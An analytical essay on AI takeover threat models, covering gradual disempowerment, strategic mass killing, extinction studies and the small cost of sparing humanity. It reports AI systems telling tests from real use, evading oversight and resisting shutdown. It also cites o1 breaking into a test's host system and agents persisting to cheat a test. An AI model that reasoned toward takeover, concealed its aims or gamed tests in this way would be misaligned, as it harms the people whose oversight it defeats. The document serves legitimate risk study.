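Whether people notice a takeover depends partly on whether they happen to see smaller failures first. A company run by AI that took the money and disappeared would alarm governments in time to act. But Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Noticing may also be getting harder. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The Singapore Consensus, also by Bengio and colleagues, adds that leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so staff may struggle to check that oversight. Noticing is not enough either. In Christiano's slow failure, many people sense that something is wrong, but their campaigns for reform don't address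 the real problem, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

Shulman complained that Christiano's wording had led readers, including a journalist at Vox, to picture a takeover without robot armies. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of the influence he meant. He still expected AI systems to take over before they could win a straightforward war against a united humanity, because humanity is not united and there are easier ways to win. A takeover might therefore involve little fighting. But whoever controls automated armies afterwards can kill people at any time, so a low initial death toll is weak evidence that people will be safe.

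People can reverse a gradual takeover at first, but this becomes harder over time. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers and had no other way to get it done. Together, the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop people from going back. People have years to prevent a gradual takeover, compared with one short chance to prevent a sudden one, but they have no specific deadline for acting.

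### Sorting by blame and by accumulated damage

In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell classified large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible. Their categories include harm caused by many developers with nobody clearly accountable, by products that have a bigger or worse effect than their makers expected, by makers who know of the harm and carry on, and by criminals or states that use AI to cause it deliberately. This helps in deciding whom to regulate but not in estimating severity, since a careless company and a hostile state could cause the same number of deaths.

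The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which arrive in one overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario as manipulation, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in similar terms, as an unintended result of many systems acting at once, with effects out of proportion to any single cause.

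In an accumulative catastrophe, society collapses irreversibly, possibly without any AI system holding power, so it need not be a takeover. It is closer to Ord's unrecoverable collapse than to his unrecoverable dystopia. People would die from hunger, disease and fighting, as they would after other collapses.

### How researchers divided the probability

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in August 2020, some independent and the rest at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

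| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Abrupt failure | Many influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically; people die out or lose all influence |
| Slow failure | AI systems pursue easily measured goals; people permanently lose some influence |
| War | Developments in AI make a war between people far worse |
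| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |

No scenario stood out. The median answer for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other" it was 20 per cent. The means were between 15 and 18 per cent, with 25 per cent for "other". The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, those in which misaligned AI systems gain control, 50 per cent in total. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to the median of the totals.)

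Respondents disagreed widely around these averages. At least one respondent gave 70 per cent or more to any given scenario, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three options no more than 10 per cent each. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The clearest shift was away from the standard "Superintelligence" scenario. Since entering the field, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for it, though perhaps only because they now thought something else would happen first.

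The survey provides little evidence about severity. It covered only existential catastrophes, and its description of the abrupt failure combined extinction with permanent loss of influence. A respondent who expected everyone to survive without power could therefore have given the same answers as one who expected everyone to die. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also acknowledge that the scenarios may overlap, and that the instructions left it unclear whether to count a catastrophe that better AI would have prevented.

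Later surveys don't fill the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still reports a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 risks up to 2030. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody took further precautions. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms, and the experts did not divide the probability among kinds of takeover. They put concentration of power among the five most severe risks, but not loss of human agency and autonomy, a separate item. This is at most weak evidence about gradual takeover, whose worst effects might come long after 2030.

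The literature has changed more clearly. The survey's account of gradual loss of influence came from half of one blog post. The topic has since become its own field, supported by a detailed argument.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of civilisation without any sudden jump in AI capabilities and without AI systems plotting together. Each AI system might do what its developer intended. The result would then be disempowerment but not an AI takeover as defined here, which requires misaligned systems.

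The argument starts from two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people alive and reasonably content even when nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it. Even regimes that committed terrible crimes relied on people, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

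Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, so most economic activity consists of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee mainly because an employer needs her work and pays her for it. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, she loses her wages, and firms no longer have much reason to produce what she wants.

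Firms may do this without wishing to harm her. An expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Companies must also pay human workers a minimum wage, follow safety rules and make social security contributions, and few similar requirements apply to AI. The advantage extends to management, since a company that requires human approval for each decision may lose to one that doesn't. Expecting automation also speeds it up, because people and firms stop investing in skills that AI systems may soon replace.

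Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say, and automated police and armies would make it less dependent on citizens' cooperation. In culture, AI systems could take over much of the writing, art and even companionship through which ideas spread. Ideas could then spread widely without benefiting the people who encounter them.

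These institutions might correct one another. For instance, voters could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures also spread between institutions. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits to change laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws bring them more profits.

The argument is weakest where it infers that institutions that don't need people will stop serving them. Retired people already live without working, and Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. But retired people depend on workers who vote and expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country. These cases show that institutions can support people whose labour they don't need, but not that this would last if institutions needed nobody's labour. The argument also depends heavily on competition putting companies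 and countries that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. A binding worldwide agreement would remove that pressure, but Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Deaths, poverty or comfortable irrelevance

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as today or richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy.

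Economic growth protects people only if their incomes keep up with the price of what they need to live. Suppose that people's share of all income falls from 100 to 2 per cent while the economy grows a hundredfold. They then have twice as much money as before, but if AI companies' demand for land and energy triples the price of food and housing, they can afford fewer necessities than they could at the start. An economy built around AI might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces this process to the point where people cannot afford to survive, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction.

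It is most natural to expect comfortable irrelevance in the early years, when output is growing quickly and governments still answer to voters, but it is much less clear that this would last. Once people can no longer defend their share of output, their survival depends on the cost of supporting them and on whether anyone with power wants to. The argument about incentives shows how people might lose their bargaining power, but it doesn't show that those who gain it would let them starve.

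### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people would fight back. He argues that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that people act on how they interpret events. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause upheaval before such AI exists. This upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, could reverse the trend, split the world into countries that adopt AI at different speeds, or send events in a direction nobody has described.

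Jedlička is right that these scenarios include few things that would slow or stop the loss of human control, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that it may fail. The disagreement is partly about timing. Strikes and boycotts have worked because employers and governments needed the people taking part, so they would become less effective as AI systems took over the work. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the danger is hardest to see. Major social conflict might preserve human control, but it might also make a gradual and peaceful process violent, causing deaths that the original scenario doesn't include.

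Another objection is that people would still own property and have votes. These are a better reason to expect comfort than continued control. Kulveit and colleagues accept that income from capital, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people well off for a time. But governments have seized property and revoked rights before, and a legal title offers little protection if nobody enforces it. In Christiano's scenario, investors keep their shares and still lose their influence.

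Aligned AI systems might also warn people and help them recover. Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues consider alignment with a developer's intentions insufficient, and the reason is competition. A truthful AI adviser could tell a company's owner that replacing the staff will harm society, but the owner might still go bankrupt by keeping them. However, good advisers could also reduce the competition itself by helping rivals negotiate an agreement and check that everyone kept it. The objection is strong if such help arrives while people still have the power to act on it.

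The table sets out what each type implies. Its entries are judgements that assume the story comes true, and they are not forecasts.

| Type | Deaths | Can people reverse it? | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system takes over suddenly | Anywhere from few to everyone, depending on its aims | Hardly at all once it begins | Little or none |
| Several AI systems take over within months and maximise production | Few at first, eventually everyone | Only in the first year or so | Months that feel like a boom |
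| Abrupt failure after years of wide use | Many in the breakdown, possibly everyone | Not after the breakdown | Years, if smaller failures occur and people heed them |
| Bloodless takeover of automated armies and agencies | None at first; later the AI systems decide | Only if people keep forces that don't rely on AI | Little, because everything seems to work |
| Gradual disempowerment with secure incomes | Few or none | Yes at first, at a rising cost | Years, without a clear alarm |
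| Gradual disempowerment followed by destitution | Many, possibly everyone | Yes at first, but not once people lack the means to resist | Years, though severe poverty may come too late as a warning |
| Accumulated damage followed by collapse | Many | Before the collapse, by repairing weakened institutions | Years of separate problems that seem unrelated |
| Partial takeover | Depends on wars and on how AI-run states treat people | Perhaps in some places, with help from human-run states | Little for the first states, more for the rest |

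## Deaths in the struggle for power

An AI system that doesn't care whether people live or die may still have a reason to kill them, because they can stop it. They can resist, switch off or destroy its hardware, or build a rival AI system. But people also run the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep the hardware working. The death toll of a takeover therefore depends partly on whether people are more of a threat to the AI system than a help, and they would become less helpful as robots took over this work.

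### When killing would help

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt describes three ways in which the struggle itself could kill people. Mass killing might make a takeover more likely to succeed, or it might help AI systems keep power after an incomplete takeover, while people are still a threat to them. Failed attempts might also kill many people before one succeeds.

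Greenblatt thinks weaker AI systems are likely to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to be nearly certain of winning without doing so. Suppose a weak system has a 60 per cent chance of taking over if it spares people and 75 per cent if it first kills a large part of the population. Killing would raise its chance by 15 percentage points, while a system that already has a 99.99 per cent chance without killing could gain at most 0.01 percentage points.

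By the same arithmetic, slight care, a very small but real motive to keep people alive, offers little protection here. An AI system that values everyone's survival a millionth as much as winning would kill everyone if that raised its chances of winning by more than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Even the very strong system would do it for that last hundredth of a point, unless the killing carried risks of its own. Greenblatt therefore expects tiny motives to prevent few deaths of this kind, though he thinks a large one could prevent many.

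Greenblatt says the struggle could kill most people or almost nobody. He guesses that it would kill about 25 per cent of people, averaged across the possible outcomes, with a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. This assumes that industrial expansion, the explosive growth of AI-run industry after a takeover, does not itself cause extinction. The guess implies that when the struggle doesn't kill everyone, it kills about 21 per cent of people on average, or 1.7 billion. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and doesn't derive these numbers from anything more basic, so they are mainly evidence that one informed person takes both extremes seriously.

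### When killing would backfire

Greenblatt also points out that an AI system might do better by killing fewer people, for example to keep human allies during a transition. Allies could operate machines, own property and command troops that the system couldn't yet replace. A massacre would give many of them a reason to change sides and would alert any government that hadn't yet noticed the takeover.

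The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on extinction risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that those who seize power break people's ability or will to resist, and rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The bombing killed about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants.

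One surrender is too little evidence for a general ratio. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain over the following year, and Britain kept fighting. Surrender also did not make the Dutch safe, since the occupiers went on to murder about 100,000 Dutch Jews. The Dutch case does show that a conqueror can win without killing most of the population.

### Why an AI might need people alive

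Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI system could mean everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everyone died in a world like today's, the AI system would probably doom itself too.

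Data centres run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. According to AI Impacts, the specialised chips inside them last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each stage depends on a few companies in different countries, and much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and known only to engineers who learned it on the job.

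A very intelligent system might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts answers that the system couldn't be confident without testing, and that if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tried. Testing would also be risky, because people would notice an AI system making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its aims. The system could instead force or persuade the existing experts to cooperate, but they are spread across many countries, which makes this harder than winning over one small group.

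The argument applies only to AI systems that care about the long term. A system indifferent to its own survival could kill everyone and perish as a result, just as some murderers die in their own attacks. AI Impacts notes that such a system would have less reason to seek power.

A commenter objects that the post overstates the difficulties because it never looks for solutions from the AI system's side. This is partly fair. With everyone dead, the system would have to power only itself, and its chips would keep working for years while it learned how to replace them. But it might not get those years, because an unattended grid could fail within days. Killing everyone too early might not destroy the system, but it would be risky, and a patient system that wanted to be confident of winning would have good reason to wait.

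None of this prevents AI systems from ruling over people. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI system could dominate the world without robots by making people work for it, but would need machines that could do people's work if it were to rule a world without them.

### How soon robots could replace the workforce

This protection ends at the point Ajeya Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), when a population of AI systems could survive and keep growing indefinitely without people. That requires robots, factories, mines and power plants as well as clever software.

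In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI will stop needing humans. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, has a median estimate of 50 years. He sees less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of it never happening.

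Much of the disagreement is about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that their software is the main obstacle. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands, and that cost and reliability matter even more. A robot that goes back to the factory every week can't replace a person who can work for 30 years. Lee expects that producing the 100 million or more robots needed to replace people will take another 10 to 20 years after someone builds a good prototype.

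Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the necessary knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She also thinks that AI systems much smarter than people might invent tiny machines that copy themselves instead of using humanoid robots.

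Lee's experience with delivery robots is a good reason to expect delays, since robots that worked well six years ago are still not used everywhere. But those robots earned thin margins, and the shortage of AI chips gives companies a much stronger incentive to automate chipmaking, although Lee questions how much faster a factory would run without its staff.

The number of people an AI system still needs matters more for estimating deaths than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. Lee thinks it would still take tens of millions even if AI made all the decisions and workers followed instructions through an earpiece, because the jobs are spread across so many places. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1 per cent of the work still needs someone there.

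Fifty million people would be about 0.6 per cent of the world's population, so dependence on human labour protects the species better than it protects any particular person. Still, an AI system would struggle to kill the other 99.4 per cent and keep the workers it needs, because they have families and may refuse to serve whatever killed them. This protection is strongest while the necessary workers are numerous and widely spread. Cotra points out that once their number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a big difference to a takeover. The AI system would then no longer have to spare everyone else to keep its human allies.

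Together, strength and dependence give four cases:

| | Still needs human labour | Can manage without people |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of winning | Reason to kill opponents, possibly in huge numbers, but to spare the workforce | Strongest reason to kill everyone |
| Sure of winning | Reason to keep workers alive and cooperative | Little to gain from killing; its other aims decide |

Weak AI systems have the most to gain from killing, but they are also the most likely to need people, so deliberate extinction makes less sense as a way to win than Greenblatt's point about weaker systems might suggest. The most dangerous case for humanity as a whole (top right) is a system that doesn't need people but still has much to gain from killing them. This case may not last long, since robots numerous enough to run the world's industry could probably also overpower its armies. A rival AI system could prolong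 the danger if people might still side with it.

### Killing delayed in *AI 2027*

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI system could plausibly stage a coup by the end of 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". The system holds off and works through politics instead, becoming a trusted adviser to officials and company executives.

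The system cites an arms race with China to get permission to build factories in special economic zones, which make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree to share power, and a single successor replaces them. By 2029 most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. The successor keeps delaying its attack because more power makes success more certain. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone, and its machines hunt down the survivors.

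*Introducing AI 2027* (2025), an announcement by one of the scenario's authors, gives 2030 as the earliest date for such a move because by then AI could have automated enough of the economy to survive without people. The scenario depends on very fast growth in robot production. Cotra puts current output at roughly 10,000 humanoid robots a year, so a million a month would be 1,200 times as many. When the scenario came out, its authors already thought events would probably move more slowly than it describes.

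By the time the AI system in *AI 2027* kills people, it hardly needs to do so to gain power. Everyone in the story knows that people would lose a fight, and the system kills them because they have become an obstacle to its expanding factories. The story therefore illustrates well how dependence might delay mass killing, but it is a poor example of an AI system that has to kill to win. People in the story grow more confident with every week that passes without treachery, but as in Christiano's abrupt failure, the system behaves well only while it still needs to.

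### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the narrower question of whether AI could kill every human if it tried. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and counted only the death of the whole species.

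RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the researchers couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would be the main obstacle for an attacker trying to kill everyone.

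The researchers didn't think ordinary climate change would kill everyone either, but they concluded that deliberately heating the Earth with much stronger greenhouse gases could make it uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear to them how AI would help bring it about. So the study didn't confirm its starting hypothesis, even though its overall message was that killing everyone would be immensely difficult.

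Vermeer lists four things an AI system would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people.

The team thinks an attempt that lacked any one of these would fail. The last requirement matters because the attacker would still have to find the survivors after society had begun to collapse. But the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to the researchers, as quoted in The Sociable. AI Impacts makes a similar argument. This dependence gives the attacker a practical reason to replace its human workforce first.

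According to the study, however, an attacker might combine several methods, and a small population of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Even if some people survived the attack, humanity could therefore still die out before long.

### Dealing with survivors later

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system needn't kill everyone in one campaign. It could take control first, as conquerors usually do, and then cause extinction by any means and over any period. Controlling people is much easier than killing them all. The Observatory also asks why a very capable system would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose.

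One commenter defends RAND, saying that it deliberately limited the study to methods capable of extinction and that losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons more effective. A reply points out that whoever rules a population can order some people to kill others or to make weapons under a false pretext. It adds that there would be no hurry, as the AI system might stay in control for billions of years.

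The objection refutes any claim that people would be safe because killing them all at once is hard. Isolated communities could hide from a sudden attack, but they would have far less chance against a ruler that could search for decades. The objection is weaker on motive, because an AI system that firmly controls the world has much less reason to kill people once it no longer needs to do so to win. It might still want to remove a lingering threat, particularly if its control were incomplete. Otherwise it would need another reason, such as wanting the land or wanting people dead as an end in itself. The Observatory allows for this by saying that extinction would follow "if desired".

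### Failed attempts

Vermeer's team would count a disaster that killed 99 per cent of people as a failed extinction attempt. An AI system that couldn't win might still cause such a disaster by trying. It might overestimate its chances, or expect its developer to replace it with a system that had different aims, and so prefer poor odds to waiting. Greenblatt adds that if many different AI systems escape control, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. He thinks precautions could therefore save many lives even if they didn't stop an eventual takeover.

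*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records an optimistic argument that very intelligent AI will probably arrive before AI can maintain itself, so a system that brought down civilisation would die out and some people would survive. The collapse could still kill billions through hunger and disease, and it would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could never rebuild.

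A system would need fewer abilities to attempt a takeover than to complete one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AI systems may acquire these abilities unevenly, and one that was good at gaining access but bad at resisting shutdown could do great damage before people stopped it. If AI systems ever make lethal bids for power, the first might well fail.

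## What it would cost to spare people, and why an AI might

Suppose AI systems have taken effectively all power, robots do the work people used to do, and no army or rival threatens the AI systems. Killing people would no longer help them win power, but they might still kill everyone as a side effect of something else, much as road builders kill the worms under a new motorway. Whether that happens depends on how much the AI systems would have to give up to spare people, and whether they would have any reason to do so.

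### Why indifference might be enough to kill

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the usual argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He and Yudkowsky later argued for the same conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

An AI can usually get more of whatever it wants with more energy and material, and living things contain energy. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. An AI could use that energy to start settling space slightly sooner, and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. It would also want the Sun's energy, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for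 the energy in living things.

Earth's living things hold very little energy compared with the rest of the solar system. By Soares's own figure, burning all of them would yield what the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. He argues that this wouldn't give an indifferent AI a reason to spare them, because it could use both sources, as long as it got more energy out of the living things than it spent collecting them.

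In a comment on the essay, Christiano thought the by-products of rapid industrial growth were a likelier cause of death than a Dyson sphere. Rough arithmetic shows how this could happen without anyone intending to hurt people. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If AI-run industry on the ground started at 20 terawatts and doubled its energy use 13 times, using a source such as nuclear fusion, it would give off more heat than Earth absorbs from the Sun. Factories that doubled their energy use every two months would reach this point in little more than two years. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so twice the heat would eventually raise Earth's average temperature from 15 °C to about 70 °C, even if nothing else changed. Doubling the heat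 again would raise it past the boiling point of water.

Greenblatt makes the same argument about industrial expansion in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks that if AI systems had full power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die. If several AI systems share power and only some want to expand quickly, the expansion will still happen unless the others fight it or reach an agreement. Even AI systems with no interest in growth might kill people through their other activities.

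Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, which might be a real rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Shulman replies that the AI systems could assign several superintelligent police to every person, using few resources compared with the food and energy that people need. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make the risk of serious trouble from people negligible. These replies are convincing for AI systems that have already won, but not for systems whose control is still shaky.

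The argument applies only to an indifferent AI, one that gives people's welfare no weight for or against, as Soares says at the start of the essay. When commenters pressed him, he agreed that showing everyone is likely to die also requires showing that AI systems are unlikely to care about people at all. Shulman thought the distinction was important in public debate because Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that death was nearly certain, and most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares answered that he mostly thinks about the galaxies, but that he still expects something he would plainly call death.

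### How a delay becomes a share of the universe

Christiano's main complaint was that the essay didn't address whether an AI might care about people a tiny amount. He thought this was the crucial question because the AI would give up so little by sparing them. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of this gain would come from avoiding a delay, because keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

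Neither of them derives the delay, but a calculation about heat gives their guesses some support. If AI systems kept their industrial heat to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, they would warm the planet by perhaps two degrees. They would still have 60 times as much energy as people use today, and could put it towards moving further growth into space.

To turn a delay into a loss of resources, we need to know how fast the reachable part of the universe is shrinking. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a ship that left now at almost the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are currently within about 16.5 billion light-years. A ship that left a year later would miss the outermost layer of this sphere, which is about one light-year thick. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share lost is about three times the share by which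 the radius shrinks:

share lost per year = 3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

AI systems that waited a year would therefore lose less than a fifth of a billionth of everything within reach. A month's delay would lose them about 15 trillionths (1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>), which is within Christiano's range and well below Greenblatt's upper limit of a billionth. Christiano thought the delay would be hours or days if AI systems improved as suddenly as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. In that case the AI systems would give up even less to spare people, since a day's delay loses only half a trillionth. The calculation assumes that the AI systems value every galaxy equally, don't mind the wait itself, and have no competitors for the space.

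Earth's sunlight is a separate cost. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd<sup>2</sup>, where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, and Earth blocks a disc of area πr<sup>2</sup>, where r is its radius. Its share of the light is therefore:

r<sup>2</sup> / 4d<sup>2</sup> = (6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>2</sup> / (4 × (1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>)<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere so that Earth stayed lit would give up this share of the Sun's energy. The figure looks similar to the share lost through a year's delay, but a delay would lose that share of all the resources within reach, not just of one star's energy. There are probably more than 10<sup>20</sup> stars within reach, so once the AI systems had spread beyond the solar system, the missing sunlight would be a tiny part of their energy supply.

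They could save still more by keeping people alive without keeping Earth as it is. Greenblatt describes three options:

| What the AI systems preserve | What happens to people | Greenblatt's guess at the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's environment | They go on living where they are | Probably less than a billionth of all resources |
| People's bodies | They live in shelters while industry ruins the planet outside | Less than preserving Earth |
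| Uploads: scans of people's brains, run on computers | Their bodies die | About a trillionth, possibly less |

The shelters would take fewer resources because the AI systems wouldn't have to limit industry on Earth. Uploads would take fewer still, because they need no air, food or living space, and the AI systems could store the scans and run them later. But many people would regard the destruction of their bodies as death, whatever happened to the copy. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person didn't consent to it and would still object after thinking it over. An AI willing to use only a trillionth of its resources might therefore preserve everyone in a form that most of them wouldn't accept as survival. Christiano thinks an AI willing to use a billionth wouldn't need to kill anybody.

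### A small cost is not a motive

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against the idea that people are safe because the solar system is so large. He uses the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune, yet Arnault won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He might spend $77 on something he wanted, but mainly because he wanted it, not because he is rich.

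Some people hope humans could earn the sunlight they need by trading with AI systems. They appeal to the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with hot dogs and buns. One country needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. The other needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns on its own, the first needs 26 hours and the second needs 50. If the first instead makes all 60 buns and 15 of the hot dogs, and the second makes the other 45 hot dogs, the first needs only 25 hours and the second only 45.

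But the law of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone. It doesn't show that a stronger country gains more by trading with its neighbour than by taking the neighbour's land. When cars became common, many horses went to the slaughterhouse because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, although they could still pull carts. Trade would protect people only if they could use Earth's sunlight to make something that AI systems valued more than what those systems could make with it themselves.

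One commenter objects that a comparison of trade with violence should include all the drawbacks of violence. People fight back when someone tries to kill them, and an AI system that preys on others might alarm its peers. Another replies that a superintelligence could build a disease or microscopic machines that killed everyone before anybody could react. The first commenter expects defences to improve along with such weapons. The objection matters while people still have some strength, but less after a complete takeover, when they would have few means left to resist an attack.

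Other commenters pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times as much as $77, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for other people would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault chooses which causes to support, and that humanity would be one possible cause among billions. But humanity would be a less arbitrary choice than this suggests, because AI systems that took over Earth would have to do something about the people already living there. Those people would also be asking to keep what they already had rather than to be given something new.

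Christiano's comparison with human spending is better. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole world, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, on honouring gods that most of them don't believe in, and on treating fictional characters well. So even an extremely small motive to spare people can matter, and the dispute is mostly about whether an AI would have one. Yudkowsky doesn't try to settle this in his essay. He argues only, and correctly, that an AI would need some motive to spare people, even if doing so took few resources.

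Yudkowsky also considers whether AI systems might stop growing long before they used all the sunlight. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Developers reward persistence because it solves hard problems. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was given a security test that required breaking into a program. A fault in the test kept the program from starting, so o1 found a way into the system running the test, restarted the program and made it output the answer. The Hugging Face break-in is a stronger example, because agents kept working for days on a test they had already found a way to cheat. Both cases make it less likely that highly trained systems would be content with very little, though neither shows that an AI would want to use whole stars.

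### Care left over from training

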